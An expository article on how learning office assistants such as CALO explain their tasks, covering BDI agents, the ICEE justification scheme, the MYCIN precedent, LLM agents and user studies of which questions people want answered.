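# How Assistants That Learn Explain Their Tasks and Plans

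## Learning assistants and what they have to explain

A cognitive assistant is software that carries out everyday tasks for a person by reasoning about them and planning the steps. It might arrange a meeting, follow up on a reimbursement or order office equipment. The user can do other work while the software runs mostly on its own until it finishes or needs an answer. Some assistants also learn, both by acquiring new ways to do a task and by adapting to the user's preferences.

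Users who delegate work this way need explanations, because if they did not watch the work, they cannot tell whether the software interpreted the task correctly. McGuinness, Glass and colleagues argue in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* that an assistant must justify its decisions to users before they can be expected to rely on it, which includes showing that its information is accurate and current. If a learning algorithm has altered the assistant, the assistant may also have to explain what changed and why.

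### CALO

McGuinness and colleagues worked on CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. The project ran from 2003 to 2008 as part of the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and was coordinated by SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. SRI's short retrospective, *Artificial intelligence*, says PAL lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, though MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) gives the number as 25 universities and corporations. SRI's goals for the new assistants included explaining their actions, as well as learning from experience and responding robustly to surprise.

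CALO was an office assistant. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020), a survey that McGuinness co-wrote, mentions e-mails, memos and a to-do list among CALO's duties. Most people have used its technology only through Siri. SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007, Apple bought it in April 2010, and the voice assistant appeared on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. SRI's *Siri* credits the technology to CALO and to joint work with EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland.

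### Beliefs, goals and stored procedures

CALO's core was a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. In a program, these terms refer to data structures. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, define beliefs as the component that holds information about the world. It could be a variable or a database, and its contents may be wrong. Desires, loosely called goals, are the agent's objectives, some of which may be incompatible. Intentions are the courses of action the agent has committed to.

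A practical BDI agent draws on a library of stored procedures to reach a goal, rather than working out how to do so from scratch. Rao and Georgeff call these procedures plans, but keeping that word for the particular steps an agent settles on in a given case is less confusing. Each procedure has a body that lists actions and subgoals, an invocation condition that names the event that triggers it, and a precondition that describes the situation that must hold before it can run.

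McGuinness and colleagues give an example that is dull enough to be realistic. A user tells the assistant to buy a laptop and supplies a specification. The procedure has three steps:

1. GetQuotes: obtain three quotes from three different sources.
2. GetApproval: have a representative of the approving organisation sign a particular form.
3. SendOrderToPurchasing: send a requisition form to the purchasing department.

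The interpreter that Rao and Georgeff describe would handle this in a loop. The user's request arrives as an event in a queue. The interpreter searches the library for procedures that the event can trigger and whose preconditions hold according to its current beliefs. Several may qualify if, for example, the library has one procedure for purchases on the company's budget and another for purchases on a research grant, and the user has access to both. A deliberation step then selects one, which becomes an intention. Its first subgoal, getting quotes, needs its own procedure, which the interpreter places on top of the first in a stack. The agent carries out whatever action is due, such as e-mailing a supplier. It then takes in new external events, such as the supplier's reply, drops goals that it has achieved or that have become impossible, and starts the loop again.

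Each step of the laptop purchase also has a termination condition, which determines when the step is over. GetQuotes stays open until the third quote arrives, and having three quotes also satisfies the precondition of GetApproval. McGuinness and colleagues point out that tasks in sequence are typically linked in this way, with the end of one allowing the next to start.

Rao and Georgeff use "termination condition" more broadly, for anything that makes an agent give up a commitment, whether success or failure. Suppose the company freezes all spending the day after the quotes arrive. A single-minded agent, in their terms, accepts that the money is gone and drops the purchase. A blindly committed agent rejects any change of belief that conflicts with its commitments, so it continues with the purchase. An open-minded agent drops the purchase if the money is gone or if the user no longer wants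 a laptop.

An agent's intentions, or commitments, are a compromise between recomputing the best action at every step and running each procedure to the end without checking for changes. Recomputing takes time, and the world may change during the calculation, while an agent that never checks will fail whenever circumstances shift. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which one agent computes a landing order and keeps to it until all the aircraft have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. A change of wind alone does not trigger a new calculation. What a BDI agent is doing now may therefore not follow from what it believes now, and the correct explanation for why it is still doing something can be that it committed itself earlier and nothing since has released it.

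SPARK, the SRI Procedural Agent Realization Kit, ran this loop in CALO. In *The SPARK Agent Framework*, Morley and Myers (2004) list introspection among its capabilities, meaning that a program can query which intentions are active, which procedure gave rise to each, and which preconditions held at the start. ICEE, the explanation system that McGuinness and colleagues built for CALO, depends on such queries. Rao and Georgeff had already given communication with humans as a reason for storing beliefs, desires and intentions as separate, identifiable structures.

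### What learning adds

SPARK's library in CALO included both procedures that people had written and procedures that the system had learned, in part or in whole, from instruction or demonstration. If people had written all the procedures and never changed them, a good manual would have answered many of the users' questions.

In the laptop example, the assistant asks for one signature in January, and in February someone teaches it that expensive purchases need two. A user who asked in January how approval works got a correct answer, but what she believes about the assistant is now false. Learned preferences cause the same problem less visibly. If the assistant starts to favour one supplier because the user accepted that supplier's quotes several times, she may not realise that she taught it anything.

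An explanation of a learning assistant's behavior must therefore refer to the procedures it had at the time. To explain why a purchase in January went through on one signature, the system needs the January version of the procedure, which is no longer in its current library. It also needs provenance, a record of where a procedure came from and how it changed, because a procedure the user dictated and one the system inferred from four examples deserve different amounts of confidence.

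### Trace, justification and explanation

People tend to use three words here as if they were interchangeable, and the laptop shows why they should not. An execution trace is the record of what the assistant did and observed, step by step. For the purchase it might look like this:

- Monday 09:10, GetQuotes started
- Monday 09:42, quote received from supplier A
- Monday 11:05, quote received from supplier B
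- Tuesday 10:20, quote received from supplier C; GetQuotes finished
- Tuesday 10:21, GetApproval started
- Tuesday 10:22, form sent to approver

On Thursday the user asks why the laptop is not on order yet. The trace is accurate but does not explain the delay. The explanation is in the justification, the full structured record of the reasons for what the assistant is doing, which connects the entries in the trace. GetApproval is running because it is a subgoal of buying the laptop, which the user requested. It could start because three quotes existed, and it has not finished because no signed form has come back. The justification can also record who wrote the procedure that requires the form.

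In the scheme of McGuinness and colleagues, the justification includes the trace. That is too much to read in answer to a simple question, so the system presents only the parts relevant to the user's question as an explanation. On Thursday, the assistant need only say that it is waiting for a signature. An auditor who asks why the assistant requires three quotes should get a different part of the same justification, probably the one about provenance.

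Keeping the trace, the justification and the selection separate also helps identify why an explanation misleads. The trace may have a gap. The trace may be complete, but the justification may connect its steps wrongly, citing a precondition that the assistant never checked. Or both may be sound, but the selection may have left out a fact the user needed.

### What expert systems explained

Programs were answering "why" questions from their own records before CALO. MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections. It applied if-then rules from human experts, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how a physician could question it.

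In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 037 in English, separating the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen) from the one still open. If the infection did not start in hospital, the rule gives strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level to Rule 003, which uses the family to determine the organism's identity. The HOW command moves down instead, showing how MYCIN established a finding. For the finding about oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

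MYCIN drew these answers from a history tree. Each node stood for a goal and recorded the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which clause had failed. Translating the rules into English was easy because they were built from only 60 primitives, each with its own translation template. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the same volume, traces the explanation facility to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and at weekly meetings the group saw that printing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician.

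According to the companion chapter, MYCIN did not encode why a rule was medically sound, so it could display the rule but not justify it. It also had no model of dialogue, and the group found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. Chari and colleagues make a related complaint that expert systems' trace-based explanations typically ignored the user's context.

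Assistants that act expose a further gap in earlier work, most of which, McGuinness and colleagues observe, explained inference and generally neither dealt with termination nor separated a step's purpose from the conditions that allowed it to start. This is fair, although MYCIN came closer than the remark suggests, since repeated WHY questions move up a hierarchy of goals, much as one might move from GetApproval up to buying the laptop. But each of MYCIN's goals was to find the value of some parameter, and it pursued each one by asking the physician or trying rules. Buying a laptop involves waiting for other people. Between Tuesday and Thursday the assistant fires no rule and draws no conclusion, and the user's question is about the wait. A list of the rules used so far cannot answer it, because the answer is a condition that has not yet been met. In the meantime, a quote may also expire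 after it has satisfied the next step's precondition, whereas the facts of a MYCIN case did not change during a consultation.

### Assistants built on language models

The assistants now in wide use work differently inside. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, it only answers prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a model combined with a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the prompt, calls external tools, keeps track of state and manages skills. It also repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a human guiding each round.

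For the laptop task, such an agent might first write a plan in plain English to get quotes, fill in the form and place the order. The harness passes the plan back to the model along with the user's request, a list of available tools and any notes stored from earlier sessions. The model then produces a tool call, for instance a search of a supplier's catalogue. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

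Seen from outside, an LLM agent is the same kind of cognitive assistant as CALO, and much of the BDI vocabulary applies loosely to it. The prompt and stored notes serve as beliefs. Written skills and standing instructions resemble procedures, and the plan in plain English resembles an intention, except that nothing forces the model to keep to it. Learning carries over too. van Duijn and colleagues see a growing role for learning while the model is in use, where earlier work concentrated on training. Some of what an LLM agent learns is therefore text that a person can open and read, such as a note that the user prefers a certain supplier, while what it learned in training is stored in the network's weights.

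The trace is no harder to get than before, and may be richer, since the harness can log every prompt, output and tool call. The justification is harder to get. Before SPARK started GetApproval, it tested a precondition, and a program could query which one. An LLM agent decides to send the approval form through arithmetic over the network's weights, and no separate entry records which condition licensed that choice. The log shows that the agent sent the form after the third quote, but not whether it did so because of the third quote or would have sent it after two.

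This applies only to steps that the model chooses. A developer can write a check into the harness that blocks the purchasing tool until a signed form exists, and an explanation that cites that check has the same standing as one drawn from SPARK. For the steps the model does choose, the agent will give a fluent reason if the user asks, but the same network generates that reason, and nothing in the design guarantees that it describes the computation that sent the form.

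## What users ask an assistant, and what shakes their trust

An explanation request is a user's question about the assistant's own work. For example, a user might ask why the assistant is still collecting quotes, and the answer has to come from the assistant's record of what it is doing and why. A request for the cheapest laptop that meets a specification is an ordinary query, however much reasoning the answer takes.

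*A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) treats the range of questions a system can address as a critical part of its design, and observes that few researchers had tried to list and organise them. The questions a system must answer determine what it has to store. For example, an assistant cannot report how long a step took if it never logged when the step started.

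### Kinds of request

A user of ICEE, CALO's explanation system, starts from one of several supported types of request and names the task it concerns. For the laptop purchase, the types that McGuinness and colleagues describe come out roughly like this:

| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why are you getting quotes? |
| Status | How far along is the approval? |
| Execution history | Which suppliers have you already contacted? |
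| Future steps | What will you do when the signed form comes back? |
| Ordering | Why does approval come before the order? |
| Time | When did you start, and when will you finish? |
| Requester | Who asked for this laptop? |
| Origin of the procedure | Who taught you to get three quotes? |
| Sources of information | Where did these prices come from? |

The wording of a question is a poor guide to its type. "Why haven't you completed GetApproval yet?" and "Why are you doing GetApproval?" both start with "why", but a user who asks the first wants to know the task's status, and the answer is that a signature is missing. Explaining why approval is needed wouldn't help someone who already knows the company's rules.

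ICEE handles this partly by suggesting follow-up questions. Suppose it has just told the user that GetApproval is one subgoal of buying the laptop. It might then offer to explain why it is buying a laptop, why approval is part of that, why the step is still open, when it will finish or which sources it used. McGuinness and colleagues include follow-ups that let users get more detail, question the explanation itself or, in effect, request a different kind of answer to the original question. The last kind is sensible because a user who asks "why" may not realize exactly what she wanted to know until she reads an answer that doesn't address it.

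### Questions a manual can cover

Some requests for explanation have the same answer whenever a user asks. If company policy requires approval before ordering, for example, the user can read that on a help page and doesn't need to ask the assistant. Other answers depend on the current state of the user's task, such as that her form has been with the approver since Tuesday, and she can't find those on a help page.

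McGuinness and colleagues make a similar distinction among the kinds of information a task system must expose before it can be explained. Basic procedure information is relatively stable and does not depend on when a task runs. Execution information is created when a task starts and includes the history of completed tasks. They add a third category, projection information, which covers future steps and the alternatives at past decision points.

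Questions about what the assistant would have done in other circumstances belong with questions about the future because both concern steps that it has not carried out. These steps do not appear in the execution trace. Even a perfect log of the laptop purchase would not show the user what the assistant would have done if only two suppliers had replied.

A procedure that the assistant learned last Friday is not in any manual, but it still counts as basic procedure information because it stays the same from one purchase to the next. This is presumably why McGuinness and colleagues list a procedure's provenance among the stable facts that the system must make available.

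### The CALO user study

A list of request types is only a designer's guess about what people want to know. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) checked that guess in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* by asking 14 CALO users 40 interview questions each. All 14 worked at SRI. Ten had used CALO for about two weeks and four for about a day.

An earlier report gives more detail on the ten longer-term users. Each had their own CALO agent and used it for various tasks. According to McGuinness and colleagues, the ten ranged from an active developer who knew the algorithms to someone with no prior knowledge of the project. The interviewers followed a structured script that asked for both free-form answers and rankings. They wanted to learn which factors users believed influenced their trust and which questions, if any, users would like to ask.

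The users volunteered 34 questions they would have liked to ask the assistant, and four common questions accounted for 16 of them. Good answers to those four would have met nearly half of the demand, but a menu limited to them would have left out the other 18.

Glass and colleagues sorted what they heard about trust and understanding into eight themes:

1. the high-level usability of a complex prototype
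2. being ignored
3. context-sensitive questions
4. the granularity of feedback
5. transparency
6. provenance
7. managing expectations
8. autonomy and verification

Transparency came first for ten of the 14 participants (71%). According to the earlier report, users mistrusted what CALO did when they could not see its reasoning. Even when a result looked reasonable, they tended to check it, fearing that it was a fluke or that CALO had used the wrong information. McGuinness and colleagues found this wariness in most of the ten, whatever their technical background or familiarity with the system. Users who know how an algorithm works in general evidently still need to find out what it did in a particular case, although ten people are too few to settle how much expertise matters.

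Provenance was the other factor that stood out early. Many users said they could not judge a result because they did not know what information CALO had used. They expected that if they knew the sources, they could trust results with little or no further checking. Relying on sources this much is a bit alarming, because the assistant can misread a good source. For example, it could take a laptop price from the supplier's catalogue but pick the price of the wrong model.

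Under the theme of autonomy and verification, some users trusted the system "25 to 60 percent" of the time, provided that they could check it. Checking removes much of the benefit of delegating. If the user has to open every quote to see whether the assistant copied the price correctly, she might as well have collected the quotes herself. An explanation could help by making the check quicker, even if it didn't raise anyone's trust.

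The other themes concern how the assistant behaved as software and as a partner. The complaint about being ignored is especially important for a system that learns, because the user has reason to expect her corrections to make a difference. If she rejects a supplier three times and the assistant proposes it a fourth time, she may conclude that teaching it is pointless. The theme of context-sensitive questions concerns the difference between a general help page and an answer about a specific case, such as Tuesday's approval form. Granularity of feedback refers to its level of detail, and managing expectations concerns the gap between what users think an assistant can do and what it can do.

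### Blaming the reasoning for missing data

When CALO gave a wrong answer, users took it for a deep fault in the system's reasoning, but the cause was often missing data. This is perhaps the study's most useful finding for a designer, because users who think the reasoning is broken will stop delegating that kind of task, even though they could supply the missing data if they knew what it was.

An assistant might recommend an expensive laptop when a cheaper one meets the specification. It may have compared the quotes badly, or it may have picked the best quote it had because the cheaper supplier's reply went to a folder it cannot read. Both failures look the same to the user. An answer to "Which sources did you use?" would show which one occurred, but an answer to "Why did you choose this one?" might not. The assistant could truthfully reply that the laptop was the cheapest on its list, which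 would leave the user more convinced that it cannot compare prices.

Users presumably make the opposite mistake too. If an assistant has complete data and compares prices correctly but has learned a bad rule for ranking suppliers, more data will not fix the fault. A user who is used to filling gaps may still keep giving it documents. The interviews do not measure how often that happens.

### How far the interviews go

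With only 14 participants, one person's answer moves a percentage by about seven points, so the 71% for transparency would have been 64% if one participant had named something else first. All of them worked for the institute that ran the project, and at least one was developing the system. They may be more forgiving of a prototype than paying customers, or harsher because they know its weak points.

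CALO was also unfinished, and general clumsiness can lower users' trust for reasons that have little to do with explanation. McGuinness and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would be interviewed about trust and understanding, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

Glass and colleagues conclude that explanation capabilities can address most of the trust concerns that users identified. They infer this from interviews, which are evidence of what users think would reassure them but only weak evidence of what explanations would do. The study did not compare users who received explanations with users who did not, so it cannot show that explanations raised anyone's trust, or raised it where it was warranted. Later experiments examine these effects.

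The inference also fits some themes better than others. An assistant that reports its sources addresses concerns about provenance, and one that answers questions about the current task meets the wish for context-sensitive help. Explanation helps much less with usability, since explaining why a window is confusing doesn't fix the window. When a user feels ignored, the value of an explanation depends on what happened to her correction. If the assistant took the correction into account but a stronger preference outweighed it, an explanation can show her that. If the correction had no effect, an honest explanation will confirm her complaint, and only fixing how the assistant learns will resolve it.

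Glass's Stanford dissertation, *Explanation of adaptive systems* (2011), focuses on how explanations can improve machine learning in adaptive systems. An explanation that exposes a wrong rule shows the user what to correct.

### What people would ask a household robot

The CALO study left open what people outside a research institute would ask. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,893 questions about robots doing housework, collected from 100 people. A robot that folds laundry differs from software that orders a laptop, but users of both hand over a chore and want to know how it went.

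The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person watched four or five short videos and read two written scenarios, drawn from a pool of 15 videos and seven texts. The videos came from public demonstrations by robotics companies and research groups, and averaged about 35 seconds. They included a robot tidying a bedroom and making the bed, and two robots putting away groceries. The texts listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a failure such as a broken plate. The researchers asked participants for two questions about the robot's behaviour in the scene, and two more that such a robot should be able to answer about its task and behaviour. Participants also scored, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question.

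They produced 2,037 questions. Wachowiak and colleagues removed 144, mostly commands in the form of a question, such as a request to clean the fridge. They found the CALO categorisation too coarse for what remained and built their own, with 12 categories and 70 subcategories:

| Category | What the questions are about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | What the robot did, with which objects, where and how | 21.4% |
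| Abilities | What else it can do, or whether it can do the task differently | 12.6% |
| Self-assessment | Whether the task was hard and whether it went well | 10.7% |
| Why | Reasons for actions, omissions and failures | 9.8% |
| State of the environment | The condition of objects, and what is available | 8.1% |
| Time | How long, when and how often | 6.5% |
| How it knew | Where its knowledge came from | 6.4% |
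| Mental state | Its understanding, opinions and emotions | 6.2% |
| Potential issues | What it would do if something went wrong | 6.1% |
| How it decided | The method behind a decision | 5.4% |
| Future actions | What it will do next, and what still needs doing | 4.3% |
| Technical details | Hardware, software, battery and control | 2.7% |

Most of the CALO question types, including history, timing, future steps, reasons and sources, have counterparts among the robot questions. This is reassuring, since the scheme's designers refined it with the help of a few colleagues. But ICEE's list had no type for abilities, self-assessment or potential issues, which together make up about 29% of the robot questions. The CALO categories cover questions about the cause, state or course of an existing task. Many of the robot questions are about tasks the robot has never attempted, or require it to judge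 its own work. For example, a user might ask "Did you do it properly?" after an assistant makes a purchase for the company. The assistant can't answer that from information about preconditions unless it also has a standard to judge its work against.

Questions about potential issues were fairly rare, but they had the highest importance score, an estimated 4.01 after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and between scenarios. Why-questions, the focus of much research in explainable robotics, scored 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. Causes are still worth explaining, since the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than half a point, no category fell below 3.5, and participants scored only their own questions. But the results suggest that a designer who supports only why-questions covers a modest part of what people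 want to know.

Questions about how the robot knew something, such as how it can tell that the food is ready, scored 0.37 points higher than why-questions, a statistically significant difference. CALO's users also wanted to know where its information came from, although the two studies differ in almost every respect.

How people learned about the work also affected what they asked. Execution details made up 36% of the questions after written reports and 16% after videos, because a video already shows much of what happened. Someone who returns to an office assistant after lunch hasn't watched it work, much like a person reading a report, so its designer should probably expect questions about what it did to be considerably more common than the overall figure of 21.4%. The dataset is a poor guide to how often users would ask why a task is not finished yet, because half-minute robot videos include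 little of the waiting that is common in office tasks, such as waiting for someone to sign a form.

People cannot always tell what a user wants to know. One researcher categorized all the questions, and a second person, working on a sample of 96, agreed with 79% of the labels. One participant asked whether the robot could tell her if the household was low on forks. She may have been asking about the robot's abilities or about the forks. Another asked whether the robot wasn't afraid that a plate would fall off the edge of the counter, which could be a question about its judgement or a polite way of telling it to move the plate. ICEE avoided this ambiguity by making users choose a question type first. A conversational assistant has to work out which meaning the user intended, and if it guesses wrong, it will correctly answer a different question.

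Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a robot that answers through a language model may make up an answer if its log lacks the relevant facts. The categories therefore also serve as a list of what to record. Questions about the state of the kitchen require stored observations of it, and questions about the robot's abilities require either a list of its skills or a way to predict which tasks it can manage.

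#### Novices and experienced users

The 76 of 100 participants who rated their experience with robots as low devoted a larger share of their questions to plain facts. Execution details made up 23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for the 24 more experienced participants, and the state of the environment made up 9.8%, compared with 3.1%. The more experienced group asked a larger share of questions about potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points) and about how the robot made decisions (by 3.5 points).

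The threshold for "experienced" was low. Participants only had to rate themselves at least 4 out of 7, and just four people in the whole sample had ever programmed a robot. The smaller group had only 24 people, so the exact differences are weak evidence. Their direction is still plausible, because someone who has never dealt with such a machine first wants to know what it did, while someone who has watched robots fail is more likely to ask what happens when it drops something.

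If that is right, a user's questions should change as she gets to know her assistant, and a fixed menu that suits her in the first week may annoy her by the tenth. The robot study could not show this, because each participant saw a given robot do a given task only once. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that users may ask about a robot's abilities when they first encounter it, and about departures from its normal behaviour after repeated use. With an assistant that learns, those departures will include each new way it has learned of doing something.

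## Why the assistant is doing this task now

ICEE, the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment, uses a single structure, the task justification, to answer many of the questions CALO's users ask about a running task. Every justification that McGuinness and colleagues build supports the conclusion that the assistant is executing a particular task now. Different parts of the justification explain what the task is for, what allowed it to start and why it is still running.

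At two o'clock on Monday afternoon, the assistant is working on the laptop purchase. It started GetQuotes at 09:10. Suppliers A and B have replied, but supplier C has not. The user sees the step in her list of current tasks and asks, "Why are you getting quotes?"

### Relevance, applicability and termination

The justification of a task in progress has three parts:

- Relevance shows that carrying out the task will further one of the assistant's high-level goals, and that the user already knows about this goal and accepts it.
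- Applicability shows that the conditions necessary for starting the task held when it started. It may also cover the conditions that made the assistant prefer this task to the alternatives.
- Termination shows that at least one condition necessary for ending the task is still unmet.

The assistant is collecting quotes because the user wants a laptop and the purchasing procedure begins with quotes (relevance). It could start because she had supplied a specification by 09:10, assuming the procedure requires nothing else (applicability). It is still on this step because it needs quotes from three suppliers and has them from two (termination).

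The parts refer to different times. Applicability concerns the moment the assistant started, 09:10 on Monday, so later events can't change it. If the user withdraws the specification that evening, the assistant was still right to start. Termination concerns the present, so it can change with every e-mail from a supplier. Relevance may last for weeks and then end because the user finds a spare laptop.

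Relevance and applicability are easy to confuse. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in knowledge-based systems, repeats a MYCIN rule that shows the difference: if the patient is under seven, do not prescribe tetracycline. The patient's age determines whether the rule applies, but the rule doesn't include the reason for having it, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. The equivalent answer about the laptop would be that the assistant is getting quotes because it has a specification, which is true but isn't why anyone wants the quotes.

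Explanations of inference did not need to cover termination. Southwick sorts them into three kinds: traces of the reasoning steps, accounts of the program's strategy, and "deep" explanations that appeal to causes in the world. All three explain a conclusion or how the program looked for it. A conclusion is complete once the program has derived it, so nobody needs to know why it is continuing.

Expert systems sometimes waited in the middle of a consultation, but they were waiting for the user to answer a question she could see on her screen. Southwick's own system from 1987 came closest to reporting on unfinished work. While assessing a claim for state benefits, it reported that it was trying to show that John was unemployed, then that it had succeeded, and moved on to whether he was eligible. It finished each topic as soon as the user had answered and the rules had run, whereas GetQuotes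 has to wait for supplier C.

### Getting the facts out of SPARK

The user's question reaches ICEE as a structured request for the motivation of GetQuotes. A component called the explanation dispatcher selects the explainer to handle it. ICEE's design has separate explainers for CALO's task manager, knowledge manager and constraint reasoner. This request concerns a task, so the dispatcher forwards it to the task manager's explainer.

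That explainer needs facts from SPARK, the program that runs CALO's procedures. SPARK makes them available through introspective predicates, which are queries that a running system can answer about itself. They cover the three kinds of information that a task system has to expose, and for GetQuotes on Monday afternoon they might return the following:

| Kind of predicate | What it covers | Facts about GetQuotes |
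|---|---|---|
| Basic procedure information | Stable facts about stored procedures | The step ends with three quotes from three different sources; a named person wrote the procedure |
| Execution information | The current run and its history | The step started at 09:10; A and B have replied |
| Projection information | Future steps, and alternatives at past decision points | GetApproval comes next; a second purchasing procedure was available |

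Each part of the justification combines a stable fact with one about the current run. Termination combines the requirement for three quotes with the fact that two have arrived. Relevance combines GetQuotes's place in the laptop procedure with the fact that the assistant is now running that procedure for this user. For applicability, the procedure lists a specification as its precondition, and the run's history shows that one existed at 09:10. The assistant needs projections only if it also explains why it preferred this task to an alternative.

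The explainer instructs a wrapper, software written specifically for SPARK, to use these queries to take a snapshot of SPARK's current state and the earlier decisions that led to it. The wrapper first identifies the active intentions and then works backwards. GetQuotes is active, so the wrapper looks up the procedure instance that produced it, meaning one use of a stored procedure with the details filled in. Here, that is an instance of the laptop procedure, which we can call BuyLaptop. The wrapper then looks up what led to BuyLaptop, and continues until it has collected everything that supports the current intentions.

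McGuinness and colleagues set three criteria for the wrapper and its format for storing the information it collects. The information should be likely to meet a user's need. It should also be useful to other parts of the assistant, such as those that learn procedures. Finally, the format should be general enough to describe other kinds of agent. The first criterion, which they call salience, carries the most risk because the designers have to guess what users will want to know. If the wrapper does not collect the names of suppliers who declined to quote, the assistant cannot include them in an explanation later.

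The snapshot goes into a database whose layout does not depend on SPARK. For the laptop, the database would record that the BuyLaptop instance established the intention to get quotes and that the condition about three quotes is unsatisfied. It would also record which stored procedure the instance came from and what specification the user supplied. Other kinds of agent have equivalents for most of these entries. For example, a blackboard system has independent modules, called knowledge sources, that read from and write to a shared workspace. The knowledge sources correspond to procedures in ICEE's database, and the records of their activation correspond to procedure instances.

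A developer who wants to explain a different task system should therefore need to write only a new wrapper. The database layout, the form of the justification and the explanation strategies can stay the same. This is a sensible design, but McGuinness and colleagues had only early indications that it would work elsewhere. They describe a working wrapper only for SPARK, and were still designing a second application, for a learning system called GILA. Other BDI agents do provide the same kinds of information. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* explains agents written in the language AgentSpeak using the triggers and conditions of their stored procedures, together with an execution trace.

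### The justification as a proof

A justification generator turns the database entries into a proof written in the Proof Markup Language (PML). PML is the core of Inference Web, a set of tools for explaining the answers of question-answering programs. The tools let people browse, summarise, check and search proofs. Reasoning and text-extraction programs already used PML to record how they reached their answers, but McGuinness and colleagues were the first to use it for task execution and learning. CALO's many components needed a common format for sharing justifications, and PML was available. Glass later presented ICEE's use of one representation for logical deduction, task processing and machine learning as one of its main features.

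PML has separate vocabularies for provenance, justification and trust. The provenance vocabulary covers information such as sources and authors. The justification vocabulary describes the steps of an argument, including their inputs, their outputs and the rules that connect them. The basic unit is a node set, which holds one conclusion and one or more inference steps, each of which is enough on its own to justify the conclusion.

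At the top of a task justification is a sentence in first-order logic stating that the assistant is currently executing the task. Three supports lie beneath it, and each rests on further facts from the introspective predicates. In English, the proof for Monday at two o'clock would look roughly like this:

- Conclusion: the assistant is executing GetQuotes.
  - Relevance: GetQuotes is a subgoal of BuyLaptop, and the user requested BuyLaptop.
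  - Applicability: GetQuotes requires a laptop specification, and one existed at 09:10, when the step started.
  - Termination: GetQuotes ends when three different suppliers have sent quotes, and only A and B have done so.

The exact condition in the last line matters. Suppose supplier A sends a revised quote. The assistant now has three quotes, but the step stays open because they come from only two sources. If the explanation mentioned only the number of quotes, the assistant would seem to have miscounted.

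"Proof" is a slightly too strong word for this structure, because the three supports do not guarantee the conclusion. If the assistant's e-mail connection fails and it abandons GetQuotes, the user still wants the laptop, the specification still existed at 09:10 and the third quote is still missing. All three supports hold, but the assistant is no longer doing the task. SPARK's list of active intentions determines whether the task is running. The three supports give the reasons it makes sense for the task to be running, which is what the user asked about.

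### Two answers from one justification

An explanation strategy retrieves information from the justification, selects what is relevant to the request and puts it into words. ICEE has at least one strategy for each type of request, and McGuinness and colleagues propose alternatives for each. Some strategies show where a task sits in the hierarchy of goals or describe it more abstractly. Others state preconditions or termination conditions, show how tasks depend on one another, or give the source of information.

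An assistant that explains itself by revealing the hierarchy would give an answer such as "I am trying to buy a laptop, and getting quotes is one subgoal in the process." To expose the termination condition instead, it would use a different part of the same proof and say, "I need quotes from three different suppliers, and so far only A and B have replied."

Both answers are true, but they help the user do different things. If she has forgotten about the purchase, the first lets her cancel it if she no longer wants a laptop. If she remembers the purchase and wonders why it is taking so long, the second lets her ring another supplier. Southwick proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on a conclusion or refute it. By that standard, which answer is better depends on what the user might want to do.

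ICEE chooses between strategies based on a model of the user and the context, which includes the state of the system and past interactions. When McGuinness and colleagues described ICEE, the user model contained only the user's preferences. It could hardly have shown whether she had forgotten about the laptop, so ICEE must sometimes have picked the less useful answer.

A bad choice of what to include in the first answer does little harm, because each suggested follow-up question leads to a part of the justification that the answer left out. For example, asking why the step has not finished leads to the termination support, and asking about sources leads to the provenance.

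For each request, ICEE can build a new justification or reuse an existing one. Reuse saves work, but the three supports become outdated at different rates. The applicability support from Monday at two o'clock will still be valid a month later. The termination support will be wrong by 10:20 on Tuesday, when supplier C's quote arrives, and an assistant that reused it at 10:30 would tell the user that it was waiting for a quote it already had. To avoid this error, an implementation should recheck at least the unmet conditions before every answer.

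### Cases that strain the scheme

#### A goal the user never accepted

Relevance, by definition, requires a goal that the user knows about and accepts. McGuinness and colleagues describe predicates and database entries that cover the assistant's goals and procedures, but not whether the user accepts them. Suppose the user's manager told the assistant to replace the user's laptop because it was out of warranty. GetQuotes would still be a subgoal of BuyLaptop, and BuyLaptop would still be active. ICEE could therefore tell the user that the assistant is getting quotes to buy her a laptop, even though she didn't know about the purchase.

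The best evidence in ICEE's records of whether the user accepts a goal is who requested it. If the user made the request herself, the assistant can reasonably assume that she accepted the goal, at least at the time. If someone else made it, the explanation should probably start with that person's name. The user can also ask why the assistant is buying a laptop, and ICEE can answer by naming a higher goal, but eventually it reaches a goal with no other goal above it. It can then only name the person who requested that goal or the developer who built it in. The user decides whether to accept the goal, so the assistant should ask her.

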